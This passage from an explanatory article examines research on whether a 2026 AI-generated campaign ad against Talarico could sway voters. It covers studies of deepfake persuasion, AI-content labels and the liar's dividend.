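FiftyPlusOne suggested that undecided voters may not be the main audience for AI-generated campaign ads. Such videos can spread among influencers who already support the candidate, which brings followers, donations and a national profile. If those were the goals, "King James" could have succeeded without persuading anyone. Paxton's campaign has not published figures showing whether donations rose after the ad's release.

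### Can a fake do damage when viewers know it is fake?

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure doing something bad in a video "might still have negative emotions about them as a result," even after recognizing the video as synthetic. If so, a churchgoer who watched "King James" could know that Talarico never drew in a Bible with a crayon and still feel a little more hostile to him.

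Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol published experiments in 2026 that come close to testing whether the ad affected voters. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were warned specifically that the video was fake, while others received a general warning or none. The specific warning reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Even people who believed the warning often relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

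The finding supports O'Connor's broader point that information can affect people after they learn not to trust it. But the experiments measured judgments of guilt rather than emotions, and participants judged strangers they knew nothing else about. By September, Texans had heard a great deal about Talarico from him and his opponents. The experiments also did not test whether the effect would last the eight weeks until the election.

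An ordinary false claim can be as damaging as a fake video. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed about 5,700 Americans a mock news feed in which some saw an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal was real, but the audio and text were about as convincing. The video also didn't make people feel worse about Warren than the other formats did.

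The study came out in 2025 but used older technology, and a video from 2026 might be more persuasive. If the result still holds, Paxton's campaign could have done similar damage by printing "Let there be six genders" on the screen and attributing it to Talarico. The AI-generated figure might have done more to attract attention than to make the claim believable.

In two experiments published in 2025, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing AI-generated material. Some labels explained that AI had made the material, and others warned that it might mislead. Every label made people less likely to believe the post's claim, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

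An AI label on "King James" might therefore have made viewers more skeptical without slowing the ad's spread. The label's design would also have mattered. Discussing the AAPC Foundation's findings with Campaigns & Elections, a researcher named Sweet said that both the legally required wording and the formatting had significant effects. Labels may also work better in experiments than in ordinary viewing, because participants have agreed to pay attention.

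A label can also reduce belief in things that are true. It might have led viewers to doubt that Talarico ever called himself a Christian who hates Christianity, although he did. A more useful label would have said that Talarico never gave the speech and that the campaign had altered some of his past remarks.

### Would voters stop believing real recordings?

Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Axios that the main harm was that bad actors could dismiss something real as another deepfake, not that AI would dupe people. A politician caught on a genuine recording can benefit because the public knows that convincing fakes exist, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

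Talarico did not claim that genuine recordings of him were fake, and he kept defending some of the remarks in them. He had an obvious opportunity to make that claim, because AI-generated versions of him had been circulating for months, and some of his least popular remarks came from old podcasts and sermons that most voters had never heard.

Talarico may have benefited in a similar way without lying, if viewers of his October reply assumed that the remarks were invented too. No poll appears to have asked Texans whether they thought he had really made the remarks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

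In a 2025 paper, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read a politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim increased support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but was largely ineffective when participants had seen a video of the scandal. It did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

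This suggests that Talarico would have gained little by denying remarks that exist on video. Denying his old social media posts or a quotation in a news article might have worked better. But the data are from before lifelike AI video became cheap and common, when people had better reasons to treat video as proof. A voter who had seen several fake videos of Talarico by November might be more willing to believe that a real one was fake.

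Persily also expected that as people saw more artificial media, they would become less able to tell true from false and care less about the difference. Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance is "tiring" and can lead people to assume that content is fake until proven otherwise. Both described a gradual change across many ads and several elections. To detect it, researchers would have to show the same people genuine political recordings over several years and see whether their willingness to believe the recordings declined.
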